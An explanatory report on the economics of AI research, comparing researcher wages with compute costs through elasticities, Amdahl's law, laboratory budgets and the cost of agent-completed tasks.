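# Researchers' wages, compute and raw materials as limits on AI research

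## What goes into AI research, and why its costs might change

AI research is the work of finding better ways to build and train AI models. Most of the research on the strongest models happens inside a few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their main research costs are salaries for researchers and engineers, and the computer chips used to test ideas. Until recently, people did all the thinking and nearly all the programming. AI systems now write much of the code and run many of the experiments, and OpenAI aims to have a system by March 2028 that can do AI research under human supervision. A fully automated researcher would do the work of a human AI researcher without that supervision.

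A laboratory that could run a thousand AI systems capable of doing research would not have to recruit a thousand people, but it would still need chips, the electricity to run them, and the metals required for both. The questions are whether human researchers' wages would still affect the pace of research once machines can do the work, and what would then be scarce.

### One idea, from proposal to release

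Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model (a program that learns to predict text and can then write it) would learn faster if it saw the easy training examples first. At this point she needs only research labour, meaning the thinking, coding and judgement that go into research, whether people or machines supply them. She reads earlier work, talks to colleagues and decides that the idea is worth a week of work.

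She then needs code to sort the examples and a test of whether sorting helped. In 2026 she would probably hand much of this to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs on its own. The agent's work is also research labour, but it uses compute, the calculation that AI chips perform. Laboratories measure compute in operations, chip-hours or dollars of chip rental. The compute used to run a trained model, whether to answer customers or do research, is called inference compute.

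She then trains a few small models, some on sorted examples and some on shuffled ones, and compares them. These trials use experiment compute. If sorting helps, she repeats the comparison on a larger model, because an improvement at small scale can vanish at a larger one. This larger trial is still an experiment, since nobody will release the resulting model. The laboratory uses training compute only when her team combines the change with many others in the final run of a model meant for release. That run also uses data: text, code, images and worked examples of tasks. People and agents monitor it, repair crashes, look for unsafe behaviour and decide whether the result is fit to release. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's account of how its researchers use AI, describes much the same sequence and notes that a failure at any step can hold up the rest.

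If the idea works, the laboratory can reach the same capability with less training compute. Economists call this a rise in algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that efficiency rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026 by one simple measure, the training compute needed to match the 2019 language model GPT-2 at predicting text. The gain also feeds back into research, because a better model makes a better coding agent for the next idea. The paper's model of this loop has the same inputs as the example, and any of them could limit it: people, if agents lack the judgement for some tasks; experiment compute, if there are too few chips to test good ideas; inference compute, if there are too few chips to run the agents; and training compute or data, if the laboratory cannot turn better methods into better models.

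All the kinds of compute can use the same chips, so a chip-hour used for one is unavailable to the others. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, an unreleased model, for security reasons. Over the following week, in the workloads OpenAI analysed, the chips allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, and researchers gave other models enough additional chips to offset about 85 per cent of the drop. They would have had less reason to do this so quickly if chips had been plentiful.

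Factories build AI chips layer by layer on discs of silicon, with copper and small amounts of other metals for the wiring. The data centres that house the chips draw electricity through transformers and cables. Manufacturers make these from copper, aluminium and steel, and the ores for those metals must be mined and refined. A laboratory can rent spare chips within days if any are available, but a new chip factory, grid connection or mine can take years from order to first output, a delay called the lead time. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that chip production or the expansion of the grid may turn out to be the constraint on progress, "rather than intelligence itself", though the company thinks a stall unlikely.

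### Elasticity, complements and substitutes

Economists use an elasticity to measure how much another researcher or chip adds. It is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. If one per cent more experiment compute, with the same staff, brings 0.4 per cent more improvements a year, the elasticity is 0.4. If the elasticity stayed at 0.4 as compute grew, doubling experiment compute would multiply the yearly improvements by 2 to the power 0.4, or about 1.32.

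Elasticities are rarely constant, because the value of one input depends on how much there is of the others. Suppose every experiment takes one researcher-day and 100 chip-hours. With ten researcher-days and 1,000 chip-hours, a laboratory can run ten experiments. Another ten researcher-days would add nothing, because no chip-hours are left. Inputs that a task needs in fixed proportion are strict complements, and the one that runs out first is the bottleneck.

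Substitutes work the other way. Suppose a laboratory has 600 test results to check, and a person and an agent can each check 60 a day equally well. The job takes ten days of work, whether people do it, agents do it, or they share it. Once the agent costs less than the person, the laboratory can give it the whole job and no longer has to pay the person for that work.

Most pairs of inputs fall between perfect substitutes and inputs that must be used in fixed proportions. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other, and when it is below one, the scarcer input increasingly limits output. Two pairs matter most for the cost of research. The first is people and AI systems, which seem to be good substitutes in writing code but much worse ones in choosing what to work on. The second is research labour, whether human or AI, and compute for experiments. It is harder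 to tell whether this labour can replace compute, and forecasts of AI progress differ widely as a result.

### Why a small bill can hide a large constraint

The input that limits AI research may be a small part of the budget. Suppose each experiment needs 5,000 chip-hours at $2 an hour and one hour of a senior researcher's judgement at $200. Chips then cost $10,000 per experiment, and the researcher's $200 is about 2 per cent of the total. If the laboratory has 1,000 hours of such judgement a month and can find nobody else to hire, it can run 1,000 experiments a month. Doubling its chips would add $10 million to the monthly bill without adding any experiments.

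If an AI system could supply the judgement equally well for a few dollars, the cost of an experiment would fall by just under 2 per cent, and the laboratory could run twice as many experiments if it had the extra chips. If a shortage of chips was already the limit, the laboratory would save the same 2 per cent per experiment, but its research would go no faster. The saving on wages therefore cannot be used to predict how much faster research will go.

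A laboratory that can buy as much of each input as it likes at steady prices will shift money between inputs until the last dollar spent on staff brings as much progress as the last dollar spent on chips. An input's cost share, its fraction of total research spending, then reflects how much a little more of it would help compared with a little more of the others. Cunningham and colleagues use cost shares as weights for adding up the growth of different inputs. These weights are a good guide to small changes from the present mix, but automation could multiply research labour many times over, and today's shares are little guide to a change of that size.

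The same problem appears when researchers count hours instead of dollars. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a job. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. If coding takes up half of a researcher's day and an agent makes it eight times faster, the whole day's work goes about 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only double the overall speed.

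Human review became the constraint at Anthropic when its AI model, Claude, produced code faster than people could check it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

The law also makes some impressive figures harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do, asked what such a rise implies for a researcher's total output. If research needed coding and other work in fixed proportion, each took half the day at the start, and nobody wrote code without a use for it, code output could at most double. It rose eightfold, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. Some of the extra code probably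 has modest value, since Anthropic's staff also use Claude for exploratory tools and long-postponed clean-up that nobody would otherwise have done.

### Three stages of automation

How wages affect the pace of AI research depends on how much of the work AI can take over. *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, offers a way to track this. It divides the job into more than sixty tasks under six headings: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI does large chunks of the task under close direction. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves.

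In the assistant stage, people still do or closely direct most of the work, and AI makes them faster. Hiring another researcher remains one of the main ways to get more research done, so wages matter.

In the stage where AI leads or works alone on most research tasks, people do the rest, perhaps setting priorities and judging results. Their pay may be a tiny part of the budget by then. Whether their time still limits progress depends on whether their tasks complement everything the AI does, as the senior researcher's judgement did in the example above.

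When AI does all research tasks, a laboratory could operate without human researchers, and its labour would consist of models running on inference compute. If AI matched a researcher but cost ten times the salary, researchers' wages would still matter, so Cunningham and colleagues define research as automatable only when AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at an equal cost. They also distinguish automatable from automated research, because slow adoption or regulation could keep people in jobs that machines can do.

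### Where the laboratories stood in late 2026

Anthropic published an index of its own automation in September 2026, using Epoch AI's scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or 4, where AI collaborates or leads, and none of the measured areas had reached level 5. About 30,000 agents worked at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. By these figures, Anthropic was late in the assistant stage and moving quickly.

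The index is a rough measure. Anthropic built it from internal records such as Slack messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's warnings that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that AI systems may be poor judges of AI-generated work. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective". A share of tasks also doesn't show how much faster research becomes. By Amdahl's law, that depends on how much time those tasks used to take and how slow the rest remain.

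In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. That ratio measures how much work people hand to agents, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly warns against taking it for the number of researchers the agents could replace. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, and says that compute may matter more as other bottlenecks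 shrink.

These accounts come from the companies themselves. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, evidence on the subject depended almost wholly on patchy, voluntary disclosure. METR provided an outside check in November, when it published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that scores on the company's combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Human researchers remained in control, and much of the gain came from their use of AI as an assistant.

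Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, but progress had only doubled. The model was new, so it can have affected only part of the year, and people tend to overestimate such gains. When Anthropic's researchers estimated a fourfold increase in output in March, the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Such a gap would also appear if some input other than labour were holding research back. METR looked for significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress and reported no evidence of them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily test that finding.

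## What laboratories spend on researchers and on compute

A laboratory's budget gives outsiders another way to look for bottlenecks, because each input's share of costs roughly indicates how much a little more of it would help. Until recently, outsiders had to use leaks, job postings and the size of released models to estimate how laboratories divided their spending between staff and compute. In October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, a document companies must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. The prospectus gives much better figures for compute than the earlier estimates, but it is less useful on researchers' pay and does not separate the cost of the company's own AI agents from other compute.

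### Estimates for 2024 and earlier

According to Cunningham and colleagues, Cottier and colleagues (2024) estimated that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. The estimate predates the spread of coding agents, so humans did practically all the research labour it covers.

For a whole company, the most widely used figures are OpenAI's for 2024. Press reports put its spending at about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute. On those figures, salaries were 41 per cent of the $1.7 billion total, a little more than Cottier's figure of one third. The percentage depends heavily on what counts as research compute and as pay.

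Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI spent three times as much on training compute as on research compute in 2024. But a company can record a trial run as training even if it never releases the model. Epoch AI estimated that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the other 90 per cent to experiments. If training and research compute together cost $4 billion, the reported split would put research compute at $1 billion, while Epoch AI's estimate would put experiments at about $3.6 billion.

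The $700 million for staff is probably too low, because AI laboratories pay researchers partly in shares. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary makes up 40 per cent of total compensation. At that ratio, $700 million in salaries means $1.75 billion in pay. The two choices together give four different answers for the same company in the same year:

| Labour counted | Compute counted | Labour's cost share |
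|---|---|---|
| Salaries only, $0.7 billion | Reported research compute, $1 billion | 41% |
| Salaries only, $0.7 billion | All experiment compute, $3.6 billion | 16% |
| Salaries and shares, $1.75 billion | Reported research compute, $1 billion | 64% |
| Salaries and shares, $1.75 billion | All experiment compute, $3.6 billion | 33% |

The last row is the best of the four for comparing what staff and experiments contribute to new methods, because it counts everything the laboratory gave its staff and all the compute they used for experiments. It is also close to Cottier's third, although this may be a coincidence. The 40 per cent is a rough assumption, and if the $700 million covers the whole payroll, some of it went to people in sales or operations who did no research.

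Whitfill and Wu ran into the same difficulties when they assembled data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek. Their headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from other staff. Their most reliable wage figures come from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI, and OpenAI's cover only 2016 to 2018. They filled the gaps with job postings, visa records and pay-comparison websites. For research compute, which they call the coarsest of their variables, they had only the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company in every year.

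Final runs also seem to account for a small share of compute outside OpenAI. Denain and Wu (March 2026) estimated similar proportions for Chinese AI companies, and Morrison and colleagues (2026) for OLMo 3, a family of openly released models, as Cunningham and colleagues report. The cost of a released model's final run is a poor guide to the cost of developing the model, because most of the compute is used to find out what to do in that run.

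### What Anthropic's accounts add

The most useful figures for research budgets cover the first half of 2026. A US prospectus includes audited annual accounts, but its figures for part of a year are often unaudited. In the table below, Anthropic's reported totals for revenue and compute, and the estimates for free access and research, come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The figures for stock pay come from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

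| Billions of dollars | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| Total compute bill | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| – for paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| – for free users of Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| – for research, training and the company's own use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |
| Stock pay recorded so far | 0.29 | 2.2 |

Anthropic spent about two-thirds of its compute bill on making new models and on its own use of Claude. That part grew almost fivefold in a year, while the cost of serving customers grew 2.3-fold. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* lists fees to cloud providers, data-centre rent, equipment leases and energy among the company's costs, so its compute bill already includes electricity.

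Anthropic's total costs are a less useful yardstick. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) reports that the company had an operating loss of $8.06 billion on revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025, including a $1.5 billion legal settlement. Without the settlement, its operating costs were about $11.1 billion. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's figure of $7.3 billion for compute that year, which would be about 65 per cent of those costs. The proportion fell to about 53 per cent in the first half of 2026 because sales and marketing costs, which include payments to the companies that resell Claude, had grown 16-fold, not because research had become less dependent on chips.

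A better comparison uses the research and development (R&D) budget alone. The finance newsletter OnlyCFO calculated in *Anthropic's S-1* that if Anthropic counted half its R&D spending as a cost of serving customers, its gross margin for the first half of 2026 would be about 55.5 per cent. That margin on $16.29 billion of revenue leaves about $7.25 billion in costs. Serving customers accounts for $2.38 billion of this, and the remaining $4.87 billion is half of R&D spending, so the full R&D budget is about $9.7 billion.

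Compute accounted for $5.9 billion to $6.6 billion of that $9.7 billion, depending on how much free access cost. The remaining $3.2 billion to $3.8 billion, or 32 to 39 per cent of the budget, covered researchers' salaries and recorded stock pay, as well as any other R&D spending, such as bought-in data. Labour's share of the expenses recorded so far was therefore somewhat under 40 per cent. This is still close to the estimates for 2024 and earlier, even though the company's AI now writes most of its code.

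But the recorded expenses leave out much of what Anthropic has promised its staff. Employees receive restricted stock units, which become shares only after they have worked for a set period and the company's share offering has gone ahead. Anthropic had recorded no expense for these units by June because the offering was not yet considered probable. NDTV Profit reports that if Anthropic had completed the offering on 30 June, it would have recorded $2.9 billion at once for work already done and another $23.7 billion over an average of about 2.1 years. Spread evenly, the second amount is roughly $11 billion a year, compared with the annual rate of about $12 billion that Anthropic spent on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year. Researchers will get only part of the stock, since it goes to all kinds of employees and some outside service providers. Even so,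 labour's share of the research budget could rise considerably once the accounts include it.

Staff numbers have also kept growing. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, roughly 170 per cent more than a year before, according to *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), Financial Express' report on the company's amended prospectus. By then Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of contributions to the company's codebase. Headcount had reached about 2.7 times the earlier number, which is in line with Whitfill and Wu's finding that headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024. These figures include staff of every kind, so they don't show whether the company needed fewer researchers for each new model, but they do show that it kept hiring while automating most of its programming.

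Anthropic's compute spending grew faster than its headcount. Over the first nine months of 2026 it was 329 per cent higher than in the same months of 2025. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that it reached $10 billion in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half. Part of the increase came from higher prices, because Anthropic had secured $5 billion of capacity through short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multi-year contracts.

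OpenAI has filed a prospectus confidentially, but its 2025 accounts became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, gives revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. Those payments include the compute that serves customers, so they don't show how spending was divided between researchers and research compute. The 2024 figures are still the best available for that division at OpenAI.

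Even a good breakdown of R&D spending would overstate how much goes to finding new methods. OnlyCFO points out that models released in the six months to September brought in over 80 per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. An AI laboratory has to replace its product almost continually, whereas a software company can sell a program for years after writing it. Much of the laboratory's R&D budget therefore pays for keeping its existing revenue, and an efficient laboratory might spend that money even if it expected no lasting improvement in its methods.

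### The bill for AI agents

The estimates for 2024 covered two costs, people and the compute for their experiments. Agents add a third, inference compute. OpenAI said in July 2026 that internal coding inference, which means running coding models for its own staff, had increased its share of research compute 100-fold in six months. The statement did not include the share itself, but the share must have been at most 1 per cent six months earlier, because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. If it had started at 0.1 per cent, it would have reached 10 per cent.

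The volume of agent work is easier to find than its cost. OpenAI's figure, reported in September, was 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents ran at once on its main internal platform, nearly six for each employee. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that the average engineer there contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These figures don't show what the work cost, since an agent may use a small, cheap model or a large, expensive one, and may spend much of its time waiting for a test to finish. Cunningham and colleagues looked for public data on inference's share of research spending, found none, and ask laboratories to publish it.

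Anthropic's accounts give a rough sense of how much agents could cost per employee. Its compute for training, research and internal use cost at least $5.93 billion in the first half of the year. That is more than $1.1 million for each of the 5,300 people it employed in September, or about $2.2 million a year, and it is an underestimate because the company had fewer employees in the first half. Each 1 per cent of this compute used by agents would cost about $22,000 a year per employee, so a tenth would cost about $220,000. The figure per researcher would be higher, because only some of the staff are researchers. Inference would then cost about as much as a good salary and would need its own line in any research budget.

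### Why a cost share can equal an elasticity

Whitfill and Wu describe a laboratory that chooses how much research effort it wants, then looks for the cheapest mix of labour and compute that will supply it. The link between cost shares and elasticities depends on the laboratory making its decision this way.

R is research effort, L is labour and E is experiment compute. A unit of labour costs w and a unit of compute costs r, so the total cost is wL + rE.

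1. At the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on labour adds as much research effort as the last dollar spent on compute. Otherwise the laboratory could move a dollar from one to the other and get more for the same money. Call this common gain per dollar v.

2. One more unit of labour costs w dollars, so it adds v × w to research effort. One more unit of compute adds v × r.

3. Labour's elasticity is the percentage gain in R from one per cent more L. That is the gain from one unit, multiplied by L and divided by R, or v × wL / R. Compute's elasticity is v × rE / R in the same way. Dividing one by the other removes v and R, and leaves wL / rE. The two elasticities are in the same ratio as the two bills.

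4. Assume constant returns to scale, meaning that one per cent more of both inputs yields one per cent more research effort. The two elasticities must then add up to one. Labour's elasticity is therefore wL / (wL + rE), which is its cost share.

In the 2024 figures for OpenAI, spending on researchers (wL) is $700 million and spending on compute (rE) is $1,000 million. The elasticity of research effort with respect to labour is therefore 700 / 1,700, or about 0.41, and with respect to compute it is about 0.59. Ten per cent more labour would cost $70 million and raise research effort by about 4 per cent.

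At any other elasticity, the laboratory could get more research from the same budget. If labour's elasticity were 0.6 and compute's 0.4, for example, one per cent more labour would cost $7 million and add 0.6 per cent to research effort. Cutting compute by $7 million, or 0.7 per cent, to pay for it would reduce research effort by 0.28 per cent. The laboratory would gain about 0.3 per cent without spending more. Managers who noticed would keep hiring until the gain had gone.

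Doubling research effort may less than double the improvements made in a year, because teams working at the same time may have the same idea or repeat each other's experiments. Whitfill and Wu allow for this by raising research effort to a power of at most one. If that power were 0.5, for instance, one per cent more labour would bring only about 0.2 per cent more improvements a year. The cost share alone is not enough to determine how large this loss is.

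The same result justifies Cunningham and colleagues' use of cost shares to weight the growth of different inputs. Epoch AI estimates that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the quantity of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. If staff grew 2.5-fold a year and experiment compute kept pace with chips, research effort grew about 2.9-fold a year with a labour share of 41 per cent, and about 3.2-fold with a share of 16 per cent. The dispute over definitions hardly affects estimates of past growth, because staff and chips grew at fairly similar rates.

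The elasticity of research effort with respect to labour matters far more for automation, which could multiply labour while compute stays the same. Ten times the labour would raise research effort about 2.6-fold if the elasticity is 0.41, but only about 1.4-fold if it is 0.16. Both figures assume the elasticity stays constant, which is doubtful for so large a change.

Growth in spending must also be adjusted for changes in prices before it can be used to measure growth in inputs. Cunningham and colleagues subtract the growth of prices from the growth of spending, but no existing price index fits AI research, because wages do not fall as the price of computation does. A laboratory that doubled its compute budget while the price of an operation halved would have bought four times as many operations. Anthropic's short-term contracts were more expensive, so each dollar spent on them bought less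 compute.

### When the equality fails

The derivation assumes that the laboratory can buy as much as it wants at the price it pays. Whitfill and Wu note that Nvidia's large share of the market for AI chips makes that market uncompetitive. But however high Nvidia's price, a laboratory that can order any number of chips at that price will still spend until the last dollar on compute adds as much to its research as the last dollar on researchers. The assumption fails when the laboratory cannot get more chips at that price.

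Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". The opportunity cost of using a chip for research is then what the chip would otherwise earn, probably by serving another customer. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in almost $7 of revenue for every dollar it spent serving customers. The next customer would probably bring in less than the average, and some of the revenue goes to sales partners, but the gap is wide enough that the opportunity cost of a research chip was very likely higher than its rent.

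If each dollar of research compute in the 2024 example were worth two, compute would count for $2,000 million, and labour's elasticity would fall from 0.41 to 700 / 2,700, or 0.26. A laboratory short of chips will therefore appear from its budget to depend on people more than it does.

A shortage of researchers distorts the figures the other way. If a laboratory has to raise everyone's pay to attract more people, each new researcher costs it more than her own salary. If hiring one per cent more staff raises pay by half a per cent throughout the company, each additional hire costs one and a half times the going rate, so labour should count for $1,050 million and its elasticity rises to about 0.51. The very large offers that some laboratories have made to individual researchers suggest that such researchers are hard to find at any standard rate. Both shortages can exist together, and an outsider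 who sees only the budget cannot tell which is worse.

Laboratories also commit to buying compute long before they know how much they will need. Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and it can cancel most of its large contracts only if the supplier fails to deliver or breaks the terms. Its compute budget for mid-2026 therefore reflects what its managers expected in early 2025, when its agents did far less of the research. If the managers underestimated how useful the agents would be, they will have bought too few chips to run them. The company can add capacity at short notice, as it did in the third quarter, but then the price that matters for its next decision is the high short-term price, which an average over all its contracts understates.

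Price changes can also alter the shares, even when nobody has made a mistake. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, the direction depends on how easily labour and compute substitute for each other. Suppose the price of compute halves relative to wages. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, the laboratory buys so much more compute that labour's share falls from 41 to 26 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, it buys only a little more compute, and labour's share rises to about 50 per cent even though wages have not risen. The share stays at 41 per cent only if the elasticity is exactly one.

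Agents also make spending harder to classify. Whitfill and Wu's model counts total research labour as the number of human researchers plus the number of AI researchers that the available inference compute can run, but an accountant would record the cost of those AI researchers as compute. If $200 million of the $1,000 million spent on compute in the 2024 example had paid for agents equivalent to human researchers, labour would have cost $900 million, or 53 per cent of the total, but the accounts would still have shown 41 per cent. As agents take over more of the work, payroll can shrink to a small fraction of a laboratory's budget even as its total spending on research labour reaches new highs.

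## What an hour of research costs from a person and from a machine

Giving work to an agent saves a laboratory money only if the finished work costs less than it would from a person. Published prices cover only part of that cost, because they are prices per token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes. An agent may also need several attempts at a task, and someone has to check whether each one worked.

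### The cost of a successful task

Suppose an agent uses n tokens per attempt at an average price of p, and succeeds with probability s. A researcher who earns w an hour needs k hours to check each attempt, so one attempt costs pn + kw. If every attempt has the same chance of success and the laboratory keeps trying until one works, it will make 1/s attempts on average. This gives:

cost per successful task = (pn + kw) / s

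If the researcher could do the task herself in h hours, her work would cost hw. The agent is cheaper when (pn + kw) / s is less than hw.

Suppose a task would take a researcher four hours at $120 an hour, and she can check an agent's attempt in half an hour.

| | Cheap agent | Expensive agent | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | 2 million | 4 million | – |
| Average price per million tokens | $1 | $10 | – |
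| Tokens, cost per attempt | $2 | $40 | – |
| Checking, cost per attempt | $60 | $60 | – |
| Success rate | 10% | 60% | 100% |
| Cost per successful task | $620 | $167 | $480 |

The cheap agent costs a twentieth as much to run as the expensive one, but nearly four times as much per finished task, and it also costs more per task than the researcher. It would still cost more than both if its tokens were free, because ten half-hour checks alone cost $600.

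The formula also gives the lowest success rate at which an agent is worth using, (pn + kw) / hw. When tokens cost almost nothing, this is close to k/h, the time needed to check the work divided by the time needed to do it, which does not depend on the wage. For the four-hour task, the threshold is about one in eight. Doubling the researcher's pay would raise the cost of her doing the task to $960, but it would also raise the cheap agent's cost to $1,220, because she checks its work. Higher wages make agents more attractive only to the extent that their cost comes from compute rather than researchers' time.

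In practice, an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again. *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025), which compared AI models with professionals on real work tasks, therefore analysed an arrangement in which an expert tries the model a few times and does the job herself if it produces nothing usable. It found that this could save time and money. With a single try in the example above, the average cost is $494 with the cheap agent and $292 with the expensive one. The threshold is the same as before, because each attempt costs pn + kw and saves hw with probability s.

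A single price per token is also a simplification, because agents reread the same files and instructions at every step, and developers charge much less for this cached input than for newly written text. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the bill for coding agents at the list prices of Kimi K3, an openly released model. Cached input made up 90 to 94 per cent of the tokens, while output made up less than 4 per cent of the tokens but at least half of the bill. On one software bug, agents that had only the raw bug report and thought briefly succeeded in 47 per cent of runs, compared with over 99 per cent when they had a structured description. The cost of the task should include the time a person spends writing that description.

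Supervising an AI agent can cost more than running it. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that spent about ten weeks looking for better neural network designs. It used roughly 2,400 chip-hours and tens of millions of tokens, and a person supervised it for one to two hours a day while it was active. At $2 a chip-hour, the chips would cost about $4,800, and the tokens probably less than $1,000. If the agent was active every weekday, the supervision took 50 to 100 hours, which would cost $6,000 to $12,000 at $120 an hour. The paper does not claim that the agent was cheaper than a human researcher.

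Agents are also less competitive on long tasks. Suppose an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of work and succeeds at half of all five-hour tasks. It will then succeed at a quarter of ten-hour tasks and a sixteenth of 20-hour tasks. If it uses $20 of tokens for each hour of work and checking is free, a successful five-hour task costs $200, or $40 an hour, and a successful 20-hour task costs $6,400, or $320 an hour. The researcher still costs $120 an hour. The agent's hourly cost would rise more slowly with task length if agents that got through the start of a task became less likely to fail later.

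### METR's expenditure horizon

Much research has no single right answer, and both people and agents spend money on experiments. In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure that accounts for both facts, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent achieves more, and above it the person does.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants must reach a fixed score at predicting unseen text, using eight Nvidia H100 AI chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up. The models are tiny by commercial standards, but the contest produced the Muon optimiser, a training method that has since spread widely. In an April note, METR (2026) attributes four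 of the recent records to AI agents.

To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two prolific contestants about six of their records. These took 142 hours and made training 9.8 per cent faster in total, or about 14 hours per 1 per cent. METR also had an AI model, Opus 4.6, estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussions. The model's estimates were too low for the six interview records, so METR multiplied them all by 1.58, which gave about 16 hours per 1 per cent. At $150 an hour, each 1 per cent costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. The correction factor could plausibly be from 1.07 to 2.62, and that uncertainty alone would put the cost between about $1,600 and $3,900.

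Most of the contestants' time went into ideas that failed. Each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." METR therefore left chips out of the human cost. A 1 per cent improvement took about the same number of hours when the record stood at three minutes as when it stood at a minute and a half. The contestants said that good ideas had become harder to find, but that their own tools and intuition had improved. METR doubts that the hours needed would stay level over a wider range.

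METR then set six AI models to work from record 78, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each had 32 chips and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Timings are noisy, so when a solution seemed to make progress, METR reran it at least 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, leaving them with horizons of zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest, with a speed-up of about 1.5 per cent, followed by GPT-5.5 at $2,300, with about 1 per cent.

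A laboratory should stop paying for an agent well before its expenditure horizon, the spending at which people would make the same total contribution for the same money. Suppose the first $500 spent on an agent brings a 0.5 per cent speed-up, the next $500 adds 0.25 per cent, the third $500 adds 0.1 per cent, and further spending adds nothing. People would charge $1,250, $625 and $250 for these gains, so the expenditure horizon is $2,125. But the laboratory should stop after $1,000, when it has saved $875, because the third $500 buys only $250 worth of work. METR proposes the saving up to the stopping point as an alternative measure, and says that it reflects an agent's economic value somewhat better but is harder to estimate.

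The horizons also depend heavily on the estimate of human cost:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

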